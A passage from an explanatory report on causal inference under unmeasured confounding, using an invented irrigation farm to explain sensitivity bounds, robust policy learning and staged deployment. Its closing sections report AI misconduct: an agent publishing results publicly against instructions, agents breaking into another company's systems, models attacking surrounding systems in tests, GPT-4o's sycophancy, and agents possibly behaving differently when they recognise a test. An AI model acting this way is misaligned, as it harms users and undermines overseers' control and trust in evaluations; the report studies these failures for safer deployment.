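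On the invented farm, the owners might discover that a schedule fails whenever a dry spring coincides with a week-long pump breakdown, and buy a standby pump. They would learn that salt is a problem only if somebody had put it on the list. The second step does at least give them a reason to ask an agronomist, who might well mention salt, what the list is missing.

### Can records show that a simulator is right?

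The owners' simulator matched the farmers' records, but, as with the AI Clinician, matching past decisions doesn't show that a model is right about new ones. Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, study this problem for digital twins, which are simulators used to predict how actions would affect a particular real process. They call a twin interventionally correct if, for every starting condition and sequence of actions, the spread of outcomes it predicts matches what would really happen.

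No number of records can prove this without a further assumption, such as that there is no unmeasured confounder. The farmers' records can't guarantee that assumption, though a randomised experiment can.

Records can still show that a twin is wrong. On the farm, half the fields got heavy watering and 62% of those had a good harvest, which is 31% of all fields. The other half might all have failed or all have succeeded if they had been heavily watered too. The success rate if every field were heavily watered must therefore be between 31% and 81%, whatever the confounding. The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990. A twin that predicts 90% must be wrong. The bounds would not rule out a twin that predicts 62%, as the planner's faulty model did, or one that predicts the correct answer of 50%.

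The bounds are narrower in groups where most of the records match the proposed action. With a soil survey, the owners could look only at the good fields. The farmers watered 80% of these heavily, and 70% of those heavily watered fields succeeded, so the bounds for heavy watering on good fields run from 56% to 76%. Cornish and colleagues extend this to sequences of actions and to groups defined partly by what happened along the way. For example, a series of treatments may be rare among all patients but common among those whose blood pressure has changed in a certain way.

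They tested the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body, against hospital records of 11,677 patients with sepsis. They used 5% of the patients to choose 1,442 hypotheses that would all be true if the simulator were correct, and the rest to test them. The hypotheses covered 14 measurements over the first four hours of intensive care, under different doses of fluids and vasopressors. After correcting for the number of tests, they rejected hypotheses about ten of the measurements. For example, Pulse consistently predicted too little chloride and too much sodium in the blood. Its developers could use such results to decide what to fix, and doctors could be more wary of the outputs that failed the tests.

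Simply comparing the simulator with the patients who had received a treatment gave misleading results. In one case, Pulse's predictions for blood bicarbonate were close to the recorded values, but the bounds ruled out one of the predictions. In another, the predictions were further from the recorded values, but none could be rejected.

A twin that passes every test may still be wrong. Cornish and colleagues also assume that the real process stays the same after testing, so the results may be misleading if hospitals start to admit a different kind of patient. The method can also test little about a new plan. The farmers never used the schedule that salts the soil, so the bounds on its chance of a good harvest run from 0% to 100%, and their records cannot rule out any prediction about it.

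For actions that do appear in the records, the bounds are wide because they allow for any amount of confounding. Assuming a limit on the strength of confounding would narrow the bounds, but the conclusion would then depend on that limit.

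## How can sensitivity analysis measure the danger from an unmeasured variable?

A sensitivity parameter is an assumed limit on how strongly an unmeasured confounder can act. An analyst can't learn its true value from the records, so they try larger and larger values until the recommendation no longer holds. If a real confounder could easily be that strong, the planner shouldn't act on the recommendation.

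### Varying the inputs of a model

Modellers also use "sensitivity analysis" to mean varying a model's known inputs to see which ones matter most to its output. Global methods vary all the inputs together, because two inputs may matter only in combination. A common measure is the Sobol index. An input's first-order index is the share of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if we learned that input's value.

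Suppose the yields from the invented farm's crop simulator have a variance of 4, and only rainfall and pump breakdowns differ between runs. If learning the rainfall would leave an average variance of 1.6, rainfall has an index of 0.6. If breakdowns have an index of 0.2, the remaining 0.2 comes from the two together, perhaps because a breakdown does more damage in a dry year. The total index includes this combined effect, so it is 0.8 for rainfall and 0.4 for breakdowns.

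The owners could use these numbers to decide what to measure more carefully, but salt has no index because it is not an input to the simulator. An analyst needs a method that doesn't require an unrecorded variable's values to judge the danger from it.

### A limit on confounding

The marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, limits how far a hidden variable could have shifted past decisions. It uses odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The model assumes that

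1/Λ ≤ (odds of the action, given the recorded and hidden variables) / (odds of the action, given the recorded variables alone) ≤ Λ.

If Λ is 1, the hidden variable had no influence on the decisions, so there is no confounding. The larger Λ is, the more confounding the model allows.

The farmers watered half their fields heavily, so the recorded odds of heavy watering are 1. They watered 80% of the good fields heavily, which gives odds of 4, and 20% of the poor ones, which gives odds of 1/4. Soil therefore shifts the odds by a factor of 4 in either direction, so Λ = 4, but this value isn't available to the planner.

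The planner's records show a 62% success rate with heavy watering and 48% with light. To find out how much confounding would eliminate this lead, the analyst calculates the lowest success rate that heavy watering could have and the highest that light watering could have.

1. Out of every 100 fields, 50 got heavy watering. Of these, 31 succeeded and 19 failed. To estimate what would happen if every field got heavy watering, the analyst lets these 50 fields represent all 100.
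2. A field that had a one-in-two chance of heavy watering represents two fields, and one that had a one-in-four chance represents four. Under the model, the chance was between 1/(1 + Λ) and Λ/(1 + Λ), so each field represents between 1 + 1/Λ and 1 + Λ fields.
3. In the worst case for heavy watering, each of the 19 failures represents 1 + Λ fields. The success rate is then 1 − 0.19(1 + Λ), or 0.81 − 0.19Λ.
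4. Another 50 fields got light watering, of which 24 succeeded and 26 failed. In the best case for light watering, each failure represents only 1 + 1/Λ fields. The success rate is then 1 − 0.26(1 + 1/Λ), or 0.74 − 0.26/Λ.
5. The two rates are equal when Λ = 0.26/0.19, or about 1.37. Both are then 55%.

These formulas apply when Λ is between about 1.08 and 1.63. Outside that range, the limits on how many fields each success can represent make one of the bounds tighter. The table accounts for this.

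| Λ | Success rate if every field got heavy watering | Success rate if every field got light watering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 48% |
| 1.2 | 58% to 65% | 44% to 52% |
| 1.37 | 55% to 67% | 42% to 55% |
| 2 | 47% to 72% | 36% to 61% |
| 4 | 39% to 76% | 30% to 68% |
| No limit | 31% to 81% | 24% to 74% |

The recommendation to water heavily therefore holds only up to a Λ of about 1.37, far below soil's value of 4. At Λ = 4, the bounds contain the true success rates of 50% and 60%.

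A confounder at the breaking point would be hard to notice in the farmers' behaviour. Suppose half the fields have some hidden advantage, and the farmers watered 58% of these heavily, compared with 42% of the rest. Suppose also that fields with the advantage always succeed and the others succeed a tenth of the time, however much water they get. The records would then show a 62% success rate for heavily watered fields and 48% for the others, just as they do now, even though watering made no difference.

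### The E-value

In that example, the hidden advantage had little influence on watering but an enormous influence on the harvest. The marginal sensitivity model allows this because it limits only the confounder's link with the action. The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed in 2017, accounts for the confounder's links with both the action and the outcome.

Suppose a hidden condition is a times as common among heavily watered fields as among lightly watered ones, and makes a good harvest up to b times as likely. Confounding can then inflate the ratio between the two success rates by a factor of at most ab/(a + b − 1). The E-value is the number that a and b must both reach for this factor to explain the whole of the recorded ratio R. Setting a and b equal and solving gives

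E-value = R + √[R(R − 1)].

On the farm, R is 0.62/0.48, or 1.29, so the E-value is about 1.9. Good soil is four times as common among the heavily watered fields and makes a good harvest up to 2.3 times as likely. The factor is then 1.75, more than enough to explain a ratio of 1.29.

A confounder that falls short of the E-value on one link can still explain away the result if it exceeds the E-value by enough on the other. The hidden advantage in the earlier example was only 1.37 times as common among the heavily watered fields, but it made success ten times as likely. The E-value of 1.9 and the breaking point of Λ = 1.37 are on different scales, so the larger number does not mean the recommendation is safer.

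### Choosing a policy under the bounds

An optimiser can use the bounds to search for a policy that does well even under the worst confounding they allow. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) compares each policy with a baseline, such as current practice or treating nobody.

1. The designer chooses the baseline and a value of Λ.
2. For a candidate policy, the algorithm finds the weights within the limits that make it look worst compared with the baseline. A record's weight is the number of cases it represents.
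3. The algorithm adjusts the policy to improve this worst case, and repeats the second step.
4. If no policy beats the baseline in its worst case, the algorithm returns the baseline.

*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) explains that the second step reduces to a search for one number, a cut-off, even though every record has its own weight. The algorithm sorts the records by how much they count against the policy, then gives the largest allowed weights to those above the cut-off and the smallest to those below.

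Kallus and Zhou prove that the chosen policy does no worse than the baseline, apart from an error that shrinks as the number of records grows. They assume that Λ is large enough to cover the real confounding, that the policy comes from a class that is not too flexible, and that every action had some minimum chance of being taken in every kind of case.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, report that Kallus and Zhou's bounds are too loose, which makes the resulting policies too cautious. Kallus and Zhou require the weights to average out correctly over everyone who received a given action. Jin, Xu and colleagues require this within every group of people with the same recorded features, which rules out some of the worst cases. Their method also tolerates larger errors in the machine learning models that supply its inputs.

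Jin and colleagues also consider a planner that can leave the decision to the people who made it before, which is useful because confounding does not bias the estimate of this option's value. If the farmers keep deciding, 55% of harvests should be good, as in the records. The planner should therefore order heavy watering everywhere only if the lower bound on its success rate is above 55%, which again requires Λ to be below 1.37. A planner that assumed a Λ of 1.2 would order heavy watering and lower the success rate to 50%. With an assumed Λ of 4, it would leave the farmers in charge, which avoids this loss but misses the 60% that light watering would give.

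The choice of criterion can matter as much as Λ. One of the paper's two criteria, max-min welfare, picks the action with the best worst case. It picks heavy watering at every value of Λ. At Λ = 4, for example, the lower bounds are 39% for heavy watering and 30% for light. The other criterion, max-min improvement, departs from the baseline only if the new action's lower bound is above the baseline's upper bound. With light watering as the baseline, it keeps light watering at Λ = 4. A planner using either criterion could truthfully describe the resulting policy as robust to confounding.

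### A test with hormone therapy

Kallus and Zhou tested their method on a case where confounded records had misled doctors. In the Women's Health Initiative, an observational study suggested that hormone replacement therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40–50%. A parallel randomised trial had to stop its hormone treatment early because the women who received it had dangerously higher rates of heart disease. One explanation for the conflicting results is that women who chose the therapy also tended to exercise more and eat better.

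They trained policies on 48,458 women from the observational study and tested them on 13,594 from the trial. The outcome combined each woman's systolic blood pressure with an invented, fixed bonus for treatment, which stood for benefits such as relief from menopausal symptoms. They repeated the analysis for bonuses between 0.5 and 1.5.

With a bonus of 0.93, policies from methods that assume no confounding did worse than treating nobody, while the robust policy did better for some values of Λ. With smaller bonuses, the best policy was probably to treat nobody, so the robust method avoided harm but gained nothing. When the bonus was large enough for treatment to help nearly everyone, the robust method treated too few women and did worse than a method that ignored confounding.

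The experiment supports the claim that the robust method prevents harm when treatment helps some people and hurts others. It is weaker evidence about how much the method would have improved women's health, because the results depend on a bonus that Kallus and Zhou chose.

### How large should Λ be?

The usual way to choose Λ is to hide one recorded variable at a time and see how much the estimated odds of the action change. If hiding a patient's blood pressure changes the odds by a factor of up to 1.3, a hidden variable as important as blood pressure would correspond to a Λ of about 1.3.

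In the hormone data, Kallus and Zhou found that hiding a variable changed the odds of treatment by a factor of at most about 1.2, except for age and other variables that strongly predicted treatment. A policy trained with Λ = 1.05 could do considerable harm if the real confounding was between 1.1 and 1.2. One trained with Λ = 1.14 seemed safe up to 1.2, and lost little if the real confounding was weaker. But choosing 1.14 means assuming that no hidden variable is as important as age, even though age shows that such important variables exist.

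Jin and colleagues applied the method to Head Start, an American preschool programme for children from low-income families. Their data covered 3,826 children, of whom 755 attended Head Start, 2,020 attended other preschools and 1,051 attended none. Hiding the child's gender gave a Λ of about 1.5, and hiding family income gave 3.6. They used 3.6 because family income was the most influential variable.

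With Λ = 1, the policy that maximised estimated vocabulary scores sent no children to Head Start. With Λ = 3.6, it sent one disadvantaged group there and assigned most other children to no preschool. Jin and colleagues point out that the second policy fits the programme's mission better. That may make the policy easier to defend, but it isn't evidence that children would learn more, and the researchers had no randomised trial to test whether they would.

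Another way to choose Λ is to use an instrument, a variable that influences the action but has no other connection with the outcome. Jin and colleagues used a lottery that decided which of 9,223 applicants to an American job training programme were eligible. About 23% of the applicants didn't follow their assignment, so those who took the training may have been more motivated or had fewer problems with childcare. The lottery gives bounds on the effect of training without any assumption about Λ. The researchers chose the smallest Λ for which their own lower bounds were no higher than the lottery's for 80% of applicants. This gave 2.5 for max-min improvement and 4.5 for max-min welfare.

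At these values, the resulting policies would train hardly anyone. The max-min improvement policy already trained almost nobody at Λ = 1.5, and the max-min welfare policy trained only about 4.6% of applicants at Λ = 2.5 and above. Jin and colleagues therefore discuss the max-min welfare policy at Λ = 2, which selects people with at least 10.5 years of education and previous earnings below $35,144. This rule is more useful but assumes much less confounding than their calibration suggested. A different method, based directly on the lottery's bounds, would train about 96% of applicants.

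The calibration also doesn't estimate how much confounding there was. Bounds from an instrument can be wide because many people ignored the lottery, even if those people had no unusual prospects. Matching those bounds makes the analysis equally cautious, but the true Λ could be much smaller. The 80% threshold is also a choice that the data don't determine. Jin and colleagues call the choice of Λ "unresolved".

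The farmers who made the past decisions may be a better source. Since Λ describes how a hidden variable affected their choices, the owners could ask them how often they watered good and poor fields heavily. An answer of "four in five good fields and one in five poor ones" would give Λ = 4 without a soil survey. The farmers may misremember, or may have reacted to things they didn't notice, but their answers would at least be about the hidden variable itself.

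### Several decisions in a row

Confounding is harder to limit when a policy makes a series of decisions, because the uncertainty multiplies across them. Sepsis patients in the data that Gottesman and colleagues used had about 13 treatment decisions each. If each decision had a recorded chance of one in two and Λ were only 1.1, the correct weight for a patient's whole record could be anywhere from 0.55 to 1.89 times the recorded weight. If Λ were 1.37, the range would be 0.15 to 9.1 times.

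*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* shows, under a closely related model, that the resulting bias can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. It therefore assumes that hidden variables affect only one decision. In its sepsis example, unrecorded conditions such as undiagnosed heart failure influence whether doctors give antibiotics on arrival, but the medical team is assumed to follow standard protocols based on recorded measurements after that. The bounds are then narrow enough to compare policies in simulations. However, if doctors also reacted to unrecorded signs later, a policy's true value could lie outside the bounds.

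*Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Lally, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) uses a parameter, Δ, to limit how much a hidden variable can change the odds of each next state after an action, rather than the odds of the action itself. The hidden variable must also stay the same throughout a patient's treatment, as diabetes would.

Researchers tested this in a sepsis simulator where 20% of patients had diabetes but the algorithm couldn't see which ones. The algorithm received the record of one patient, treated under a policy that chose well half the time and at random otherwise, and looked for decisions that would have been better for that patient. To choose Δ, the researchers hid each vital sign in turn, which assumes that no hidden variable matters more than the most important recorded one.

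| Patients | Average gain that the method estimated | Average gain in the full simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 10 with diabetes | 3.4 ± 10.9 | 7.4 ± 10.7 |
| 10 without diabetes | −0.5 ± 9.1 | 5.0 ± 7.4 |

The scale runs from −10 for death to 10 for discharge from hospital. The policies improved the average result in both groups, even though the pessimistic estimate for patients without diabetes was a small loss. Each group had only ten records and the results varied widely, so this is weak evidence about the size of the gain. But it illustrates that an optimiser can find a good policy even when its estimate is too pessimistic.

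### Measured stand-ins for the hidden variable

Sometimes the confounder is unrecorded, but the data include proxies, which are variables that carry information about it. Proximal methods use two proxies to estimate an action's effect exactly, without choosing a Λ. One may be related to the action but doesn't directly affect the outcome, and the other may be related to the outcome but isn't affected by the action.

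Suppose the farmers on the invented farm wrote down whether they thought each field's soil was good or poor, and a drone recorded whether the wild grass at the edge of each field was tall. The farmers' opinion guided the watering but had no other effect on the crop. The grass grew better on good soil but got no irrigation.

| | Fields with tall grass | Good harvests |
|---|---|---|
| **Heavily watered, farmers thought the soil good** | 84% | 66% |
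| **Heavily watered, farmers thought the soil poor** | 66% | 54% |
| **All fields on the farm** | 60% | Unknown under heavy watering |

The two groups of heavily watered fields differ by 18 percentage points in tall grass and by 12 points in good harvests, so each point of tall grass corresponds to two thirds of a point in the success rate. The farm as a whole has six points less tall grass than the second group, so heavy watering everywhere should give a success rate four points lower, at 50%. This estimate is correct, and the planner found it without a soil survey.

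The calculation fails if the farmers also spread more fertiliser on the fields they thought good, because their opinion would then affect the harvest through the fertiliser too. It also fails if tall grass is equally common on good and poor soil, because the grass would then carry no information about the soil. If soil and drainage are both hidden and vary separately, one yes-or-no stand-in is not enough.

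Tang and Wang (2026), in *Proximal Causal Learning under Unmeasured Confounding*, train neural networks to construct the stand-ins from recorded variables, so nobody has to pick them by hand. On a standard benchmark, the method's error in estimating individual effects for new cases was 18.6% lower than the best alternative's. But they acknowledge that their training objectives can't confirm that the stand-ins meet the necessary conditions, because the confounder is unobserved. Proximal methods therefore replace the untestable assumption that there is no hidden confounder with other untestable assumptions. These may be easier to defend when somebody can explain where each stand-in comes from, as with the grass, than when a network has constructed it.

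### Are the bounds too wide to guide action?

At Λ = 4, the effect of switching the whole farm from light to heavy watering could be anything from a loss of 29 percentage points to a gain of 46. With no limit on Λ, the range always includes zero, so *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* describes Manski's bounds as too conservative to show which action is better. One could reasonably object that a planner learns nothing from such ranges. This objection is hard to dismiss, because the cautious policies in the job training results trained almost nobody.

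Assuming less extreme confounding gives narrower bounds. Kallus and Zhou offer a version in which the hidden variable can strongly affect some decisions, but its average effect on decisions is limited. This suits cases where decision-makers usually followed the recorded information and made occasional exceptions. However, the analyst also has to choose this second limit.

Planning for the full worst case may also be too cautious. Jin and colleagues simulated data with a true Λ of about 4.5 and found that their max-min improvement policy performed best when they set the assumed value to about 2.7. The simulated confounding was strong, but it didn't act in the most damaging way possible for every person. A designer can't rely on this in general, because the best value depends on the unmeasured confounder.

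Another criterion, minimax regret, yields a definite policy even when the range includes zero. It minimises the largest possible shortfall from the best policy. For the farm at Λ = 4, this means heavily watering a randomly chosen 46/(46 + 29) of the fields, or about three fifths. The success rate would be about 54%, slightly below the farmers' 55%, but the policy would also be a randomised experiment, from which the owners could learn that light watering works better.

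Bounds that allow a large effect in either direction also give the owners a reason to buy a soil survey. They would have no such reason if they relied on the records' single estimate of a 14-point advantage.

### Hidden variables outside the model

All these bounds concern the chance of a good harvest, so they cover soil but not groundwater, which the planner could drain even if Λ were 1. The owners could include groundwater in the outcome and calculate bounds for that, but they would first need to know how past watering affected the water table and decide how many good harvests a metre of groundwater is worth.

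As with Manski's bounds, the records can't rule out any prediction about a schedule the farmers never used, whatever value of Λ the analyst chooses.

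## What does staged deployment find that earlier tests miss?

The owners of the invented farm eventually have to use an untried schedule on real fields to find out what it does. Staged deployment means releasing a plan or system to growing shares of its final setting and deciding at each step whether to continue, stop or go back. It can reveal harm from variables that nobody listed, such as salt, because they are present in real fields even if the simulator omits them. But somebody has to notice the harm while it is still small enough to undo.

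### From records to full use

For the invented irrigation planner, the stages could look like this.

| Stage | What the owners do | What they can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Offline check | Test the schedule on old records and in a simulator | Whether it fails under conditions somebody thought to include |
| Shadow run | Let the planner issue orders from live data while the farmers carry on as before | Whether it copes with broken sensors, and where it disagrees with the farmers |
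| Small randomised trial | Draw lots to decide which fields follow the planner | What its orders do to the harvest |
| Wider release | Let a quarter of the fields follow it, then half | Rarer failures, and effects that depend on the number of fields |
| Full use | Let every field follow it, and keep monitoring | Slow changes in the soil, the weather or the planner |

A shadow run is cheap and safe, but it gives no evidence about what the planner's orders would do, because nobody follows them. If the planner orders heavy watering and the farmer waters lightly, the harvest shows only the effect of light watering. The owners can still learn from the disagreement by asking the farmer why he held back, and he may tell them about the soil.

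Before the trial starts, the owners should write down which results would make them stop. Otherwise they will have to decide after they have spent money on the planner and want it to work. Suppose they water 50 trial fields heavily and plan to stop if fewer than 20 have a good harvest. If heavy watering matches the farmers' 55% success rate, they will stop by mistake about 1% of the time. If only 30% of such fields succeed, they will stop 92% of the time. But heavy watering's true success rate on this farm is 50%, and at that rate they would stop only 6% of the time, so a simple rule like this will usually miss a modest loss even though it detects large ones well.

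The owners also have to keep the old schedule, and the farmers who know how to run it, until they are confident that they won't need to go back to it.

### Why random assignment balances hidden variables

Farmers preferred to water good soil heavily, which added 24 points to heavy watering's apparent success in the old records. Now suppose the owners pick 100 trial fields, 50 of which happen to have good soil, and draw lots to decide which 50 fields get heavy watering. The soil can't influence the draw, so the causal graph no longer has an arrow from soil to watering.

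Chance still leaves some imbalance. The difference between the two groups' shares of good soil has a standard deviation of about ten percentage points, which shifts the comparison of harvests by about four points in either direction. With 1,000 fields, the shift is about 1.3 points. The random draw also balances drainage, slope and every other feature of the fields that was fixed beforehand, including things nobody has thought of, whereas adjustment can balance only recorded variables.

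A small trial can still give the wrong answer. Light watering is better by ten points, but heavy watering would do better in about 13% of trials with 100 fields. The owners would need almost 400 fields in each group for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level. Even a large trial compares only averages, which can hide a better policy, as in the greedy casino.

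### How much can a trial without failures rule out?

Suppose the owners also want to know how often the planner's orders flood a field. They run 300 trials and see no floods. If the chance of a flood is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is about 4.9%, so 1% is roughly the highest flood rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence. For any number of trials, the upper limit is

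p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n when n is large.

| Trials with no failure | Highest failure rate left open | Failures at that rate in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower than the limit, or even zero. But a failure that happens once in 10,000 uses has only a 3% chance of appearing in 300 trials, and would happen about 100 times in a million uses. OpenAI says more than 1.2 billion people use its chatbot ChatGPT every week (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users*). A failure that affected one in a million of those users each week would affect about 1,200 people.

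The trials must also be independent. If the owners watered ten fields on 30 nights each, and flooding depends mainly on how a field drains, the 300 waterings count as only ten trials. Up to 26% of the farm's fields could then still be prone to flooding.

### A formal test for each new policy

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, turn the decision to adopt a new policy into a statistical test.

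1. The user chooses a minimum performance, such as that of the current policy, and an acceptable chance of error δ, such as 5%.
2. The algorithm sets aside a fifth of the records for finding a new policy and keeps the rest for testing it.
3. It searches the first part for a single candidate that it expects to perform well and pass the test.
4. It uses importance sampling on the second part to calculate a lower bound on the candidate's performance, with confidence 1 − δ.
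5. If the bound is at least the minimum, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the current policy stays in place.

The algorithm tests only one candidate because each extra one gives it another chance to approve a bad policy by luck. Testing two on the same data could double the error rate.

Thomas and colleagues compared three ways of calculating the bound. The strictest adds no simplifying assumptions but needs more data. On Mountain Car, a standard simulated task, the strictest method produced an improvement from 900 recorded attempts, or 400 with an extra safeguard against overfitting. In repeated use, a looser method could sometimes guarantee an improvement after 50 attempts. Across the three test problems, one of which used real marketing data, the algorithm wrongly approved a policy less than 0.6% of the time, below the 5% it allowed.

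The guarantee weakens when people run the test repeatedly. If each round has at most a probability δ of approving a bad policy, the original paper put the chance of approving at least one over k rounds at no more than 2δ. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this limit to kδ. Ten rounds at 5% each could therefore carry a total risk of up to 50%. To keep the total risk over ten rounds to at most 5%, owners can use 0.5% for each round.

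Importance sampling also requires the true probability of each past action, which the farmers' records don't provide. Suppose the owners had 10,000 of these records, set the minimum at the farmers' 55% and assumed that every field had an even chance of heavy watering. The estimated success rate for heavy watering would be about 62%, with a lower bound of about 60%. Heavy watering would pass easily, and using it would lower the actual success rate to 50%. If the watering in the recorded fields had been chosen by lot, the owners would know the probabilities, and heavy watering would almost certainly fail. Light watering would have about an even chance of passing with 900 test fields, which would take a farm with 200 fields more than four seasons to provide.

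Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantee is only approximate if the environment changes. Later methods keep a safe fallback but use it in different ways. In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2025) let a policy defer on individual cases, either to a safe default or to an expert. Their algorithm finds a set of policies that look almost equally good and can defer wherever they disagree with the best-looking one. This would suit a planner whose plans work well on most fields but are uncertain for a few. However, the method assumes no hidden confounder, so it would need trial data here too.

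In *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues instead limit how far a new policy can depart from a safe one by capping how much more likely any action can become, as a quantilizer does. They use data from the safe policy to set the cap so that the expected loss from breaking the user's constraints stays within a chosen tolerance. In a biological molecule design task, moderate caution improved the results because the system wasted fewer attempts on infeasible designs. Setting the cap requires no new trials, but the guarantee depends on the environment staying the same.

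*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies language-model systems that generate N answers and keep the one with the highest score. On a set of mathematics problems, accuracy peaked and then fell as N rose, much like the true score in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments. The paper's cautious rule is to use the N with the highest lower bound on improvement, or to generate only one answer if no bound is positive. With this rule, a trial can determine how many answers to generate, provided that somebody can check them.

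An operator may also want to check safety continuously instead of at the end of a trial. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi, 2026) proposes a certificate for language models that is meant to hold at every round of a deployment, so that checking often doesn't invalidate it. *InvEvolve* (2026), which uses language models to write inventory policies, tests each policy on replayed data before deployment. *InvEvolve*'s guarantee depends on a limit on how much the replay can differ from real use, and someone has to justify that limit, as with the sensitivity parameter Λ.

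### Four ways to miss the harm

A trial won't detect harm to a variable that nobody records. If the owners measure only the harvest, for example, they will miss a falling water table, however many fields the trial includes. Random assignment makes a comparison fair for the variables people measure, but people still have to choose what to measure.

**The harm comes later.** Suppose the old schedule yields 16 tonnes per field each year. The new schedule, which leaves salt in the soil, yields 17 in its first season, then loses another half a tonne each year. It is ahead for two seasons, level in the third and behind from the fourth, so it would look better in a one-season trial. The owners could run a longer trial or measure an early sign such as salt in the soil, but they would only know to measure salt if they already suspected it.

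**The effect appears only at scale or spreads between groups.** Suppose rain can replace the extra water that 40 fields use. A trial on 20 fields would not lower the water table, but full use on 200 would take five times as much extra water as the rain replaces. Trial fields can also affect the fields they are compared with. If they all share a pipe, and heavy watering lowers the pressure everywhere, every field may lose a tonne. The difference between the groups stays the same, so the comparison does not reveal the loss. The owners could avoid this by randomly assigning whole farms with separate water supplies, but they would then have far fewer independent units to compare.

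**Some actions can't be reversed.** OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an AI agent that published its results on a public website during an internal evaluation, despite instructions to share them only within the company. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people working on the same public benchmark had already used the method in their own entries. The consequences seem to have been mild. If the agent had published private data, switching it off would have prevented further leaks but not recovered the data.

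### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had to withdraw a GPT-4o update from ChatGPT even though it had passed several stages of testing. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trained the model on a combination of reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI did not report an experiment that separated the changes' effects.

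The offline evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, because some of them were more concerned about the change in tone and style. None of the deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy either. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' unease and the positive results, and it launched the update.

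The A/B test relied on ratings, preferences between answers and usage patterns, so it measured much the same user approval that the new training signal rewarded. A larger test of this kind would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. El and Zou's experiments had a similar gap between approval and truthfulness, but they measured both.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback worked, but OpenAI could not undo the advice people had already received. A release that takes a day leaves little time to learn from one group before the next gets access. A slower release would probably have exposed fewer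 people, though the warning signs might have taken longer to appear.

OpenAI's first account of the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user may like a flattering answer today and regret following it next month, so part of the harm was both delayed and unmeasured.

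OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release and comment on them directly. The comments from volunteers and testers seem most useful for finding the next omitted variable, because people can describe a problem that has no metric yet, while a sycophancy test will mainly catch sycophancy.

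### Staged release of AI agents in 2026

By 2026, OpenAI was using staged access for agents that could work unsupervised for long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes giving staff limited access to one such model. The model's persistence led to unwanted actions that the existing evaluations had missed. In some cases, each step looked acceptable but the whole sequence did not.

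OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added monitoring that checks the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

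This is good evidence that limited use can find failures that earlier tests miss. It is weaker evidence that the safeguards will catch new kinds of failure, because the replay used a small set of situations in which the model had already misbehaved. OpenAI itself also chose what to report and judged how severe the failures were.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes delays to a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra. After agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into another company's systems, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back some larger runs for longer. It restarted one large run on 28 August after introducing stricter security requirements. It planned to offer Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers first.

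OpenAI also tested whether models would attack surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task. Without production safeguards, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. This is a large improvement, but even 300 tests without an attempt would not rule out an attempt rate of about 1%, and an agent that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

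Other releases in 2026 also began with small groups:

- In June, OpenAI planned to offer GPT-5.6 only to selected partners at first, at the request of the US administration, as McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, reports.
- In September, a limited set of organisations got Astra first, with paying users and software developers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).
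- In November, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers and planned wider access over the following weeks, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

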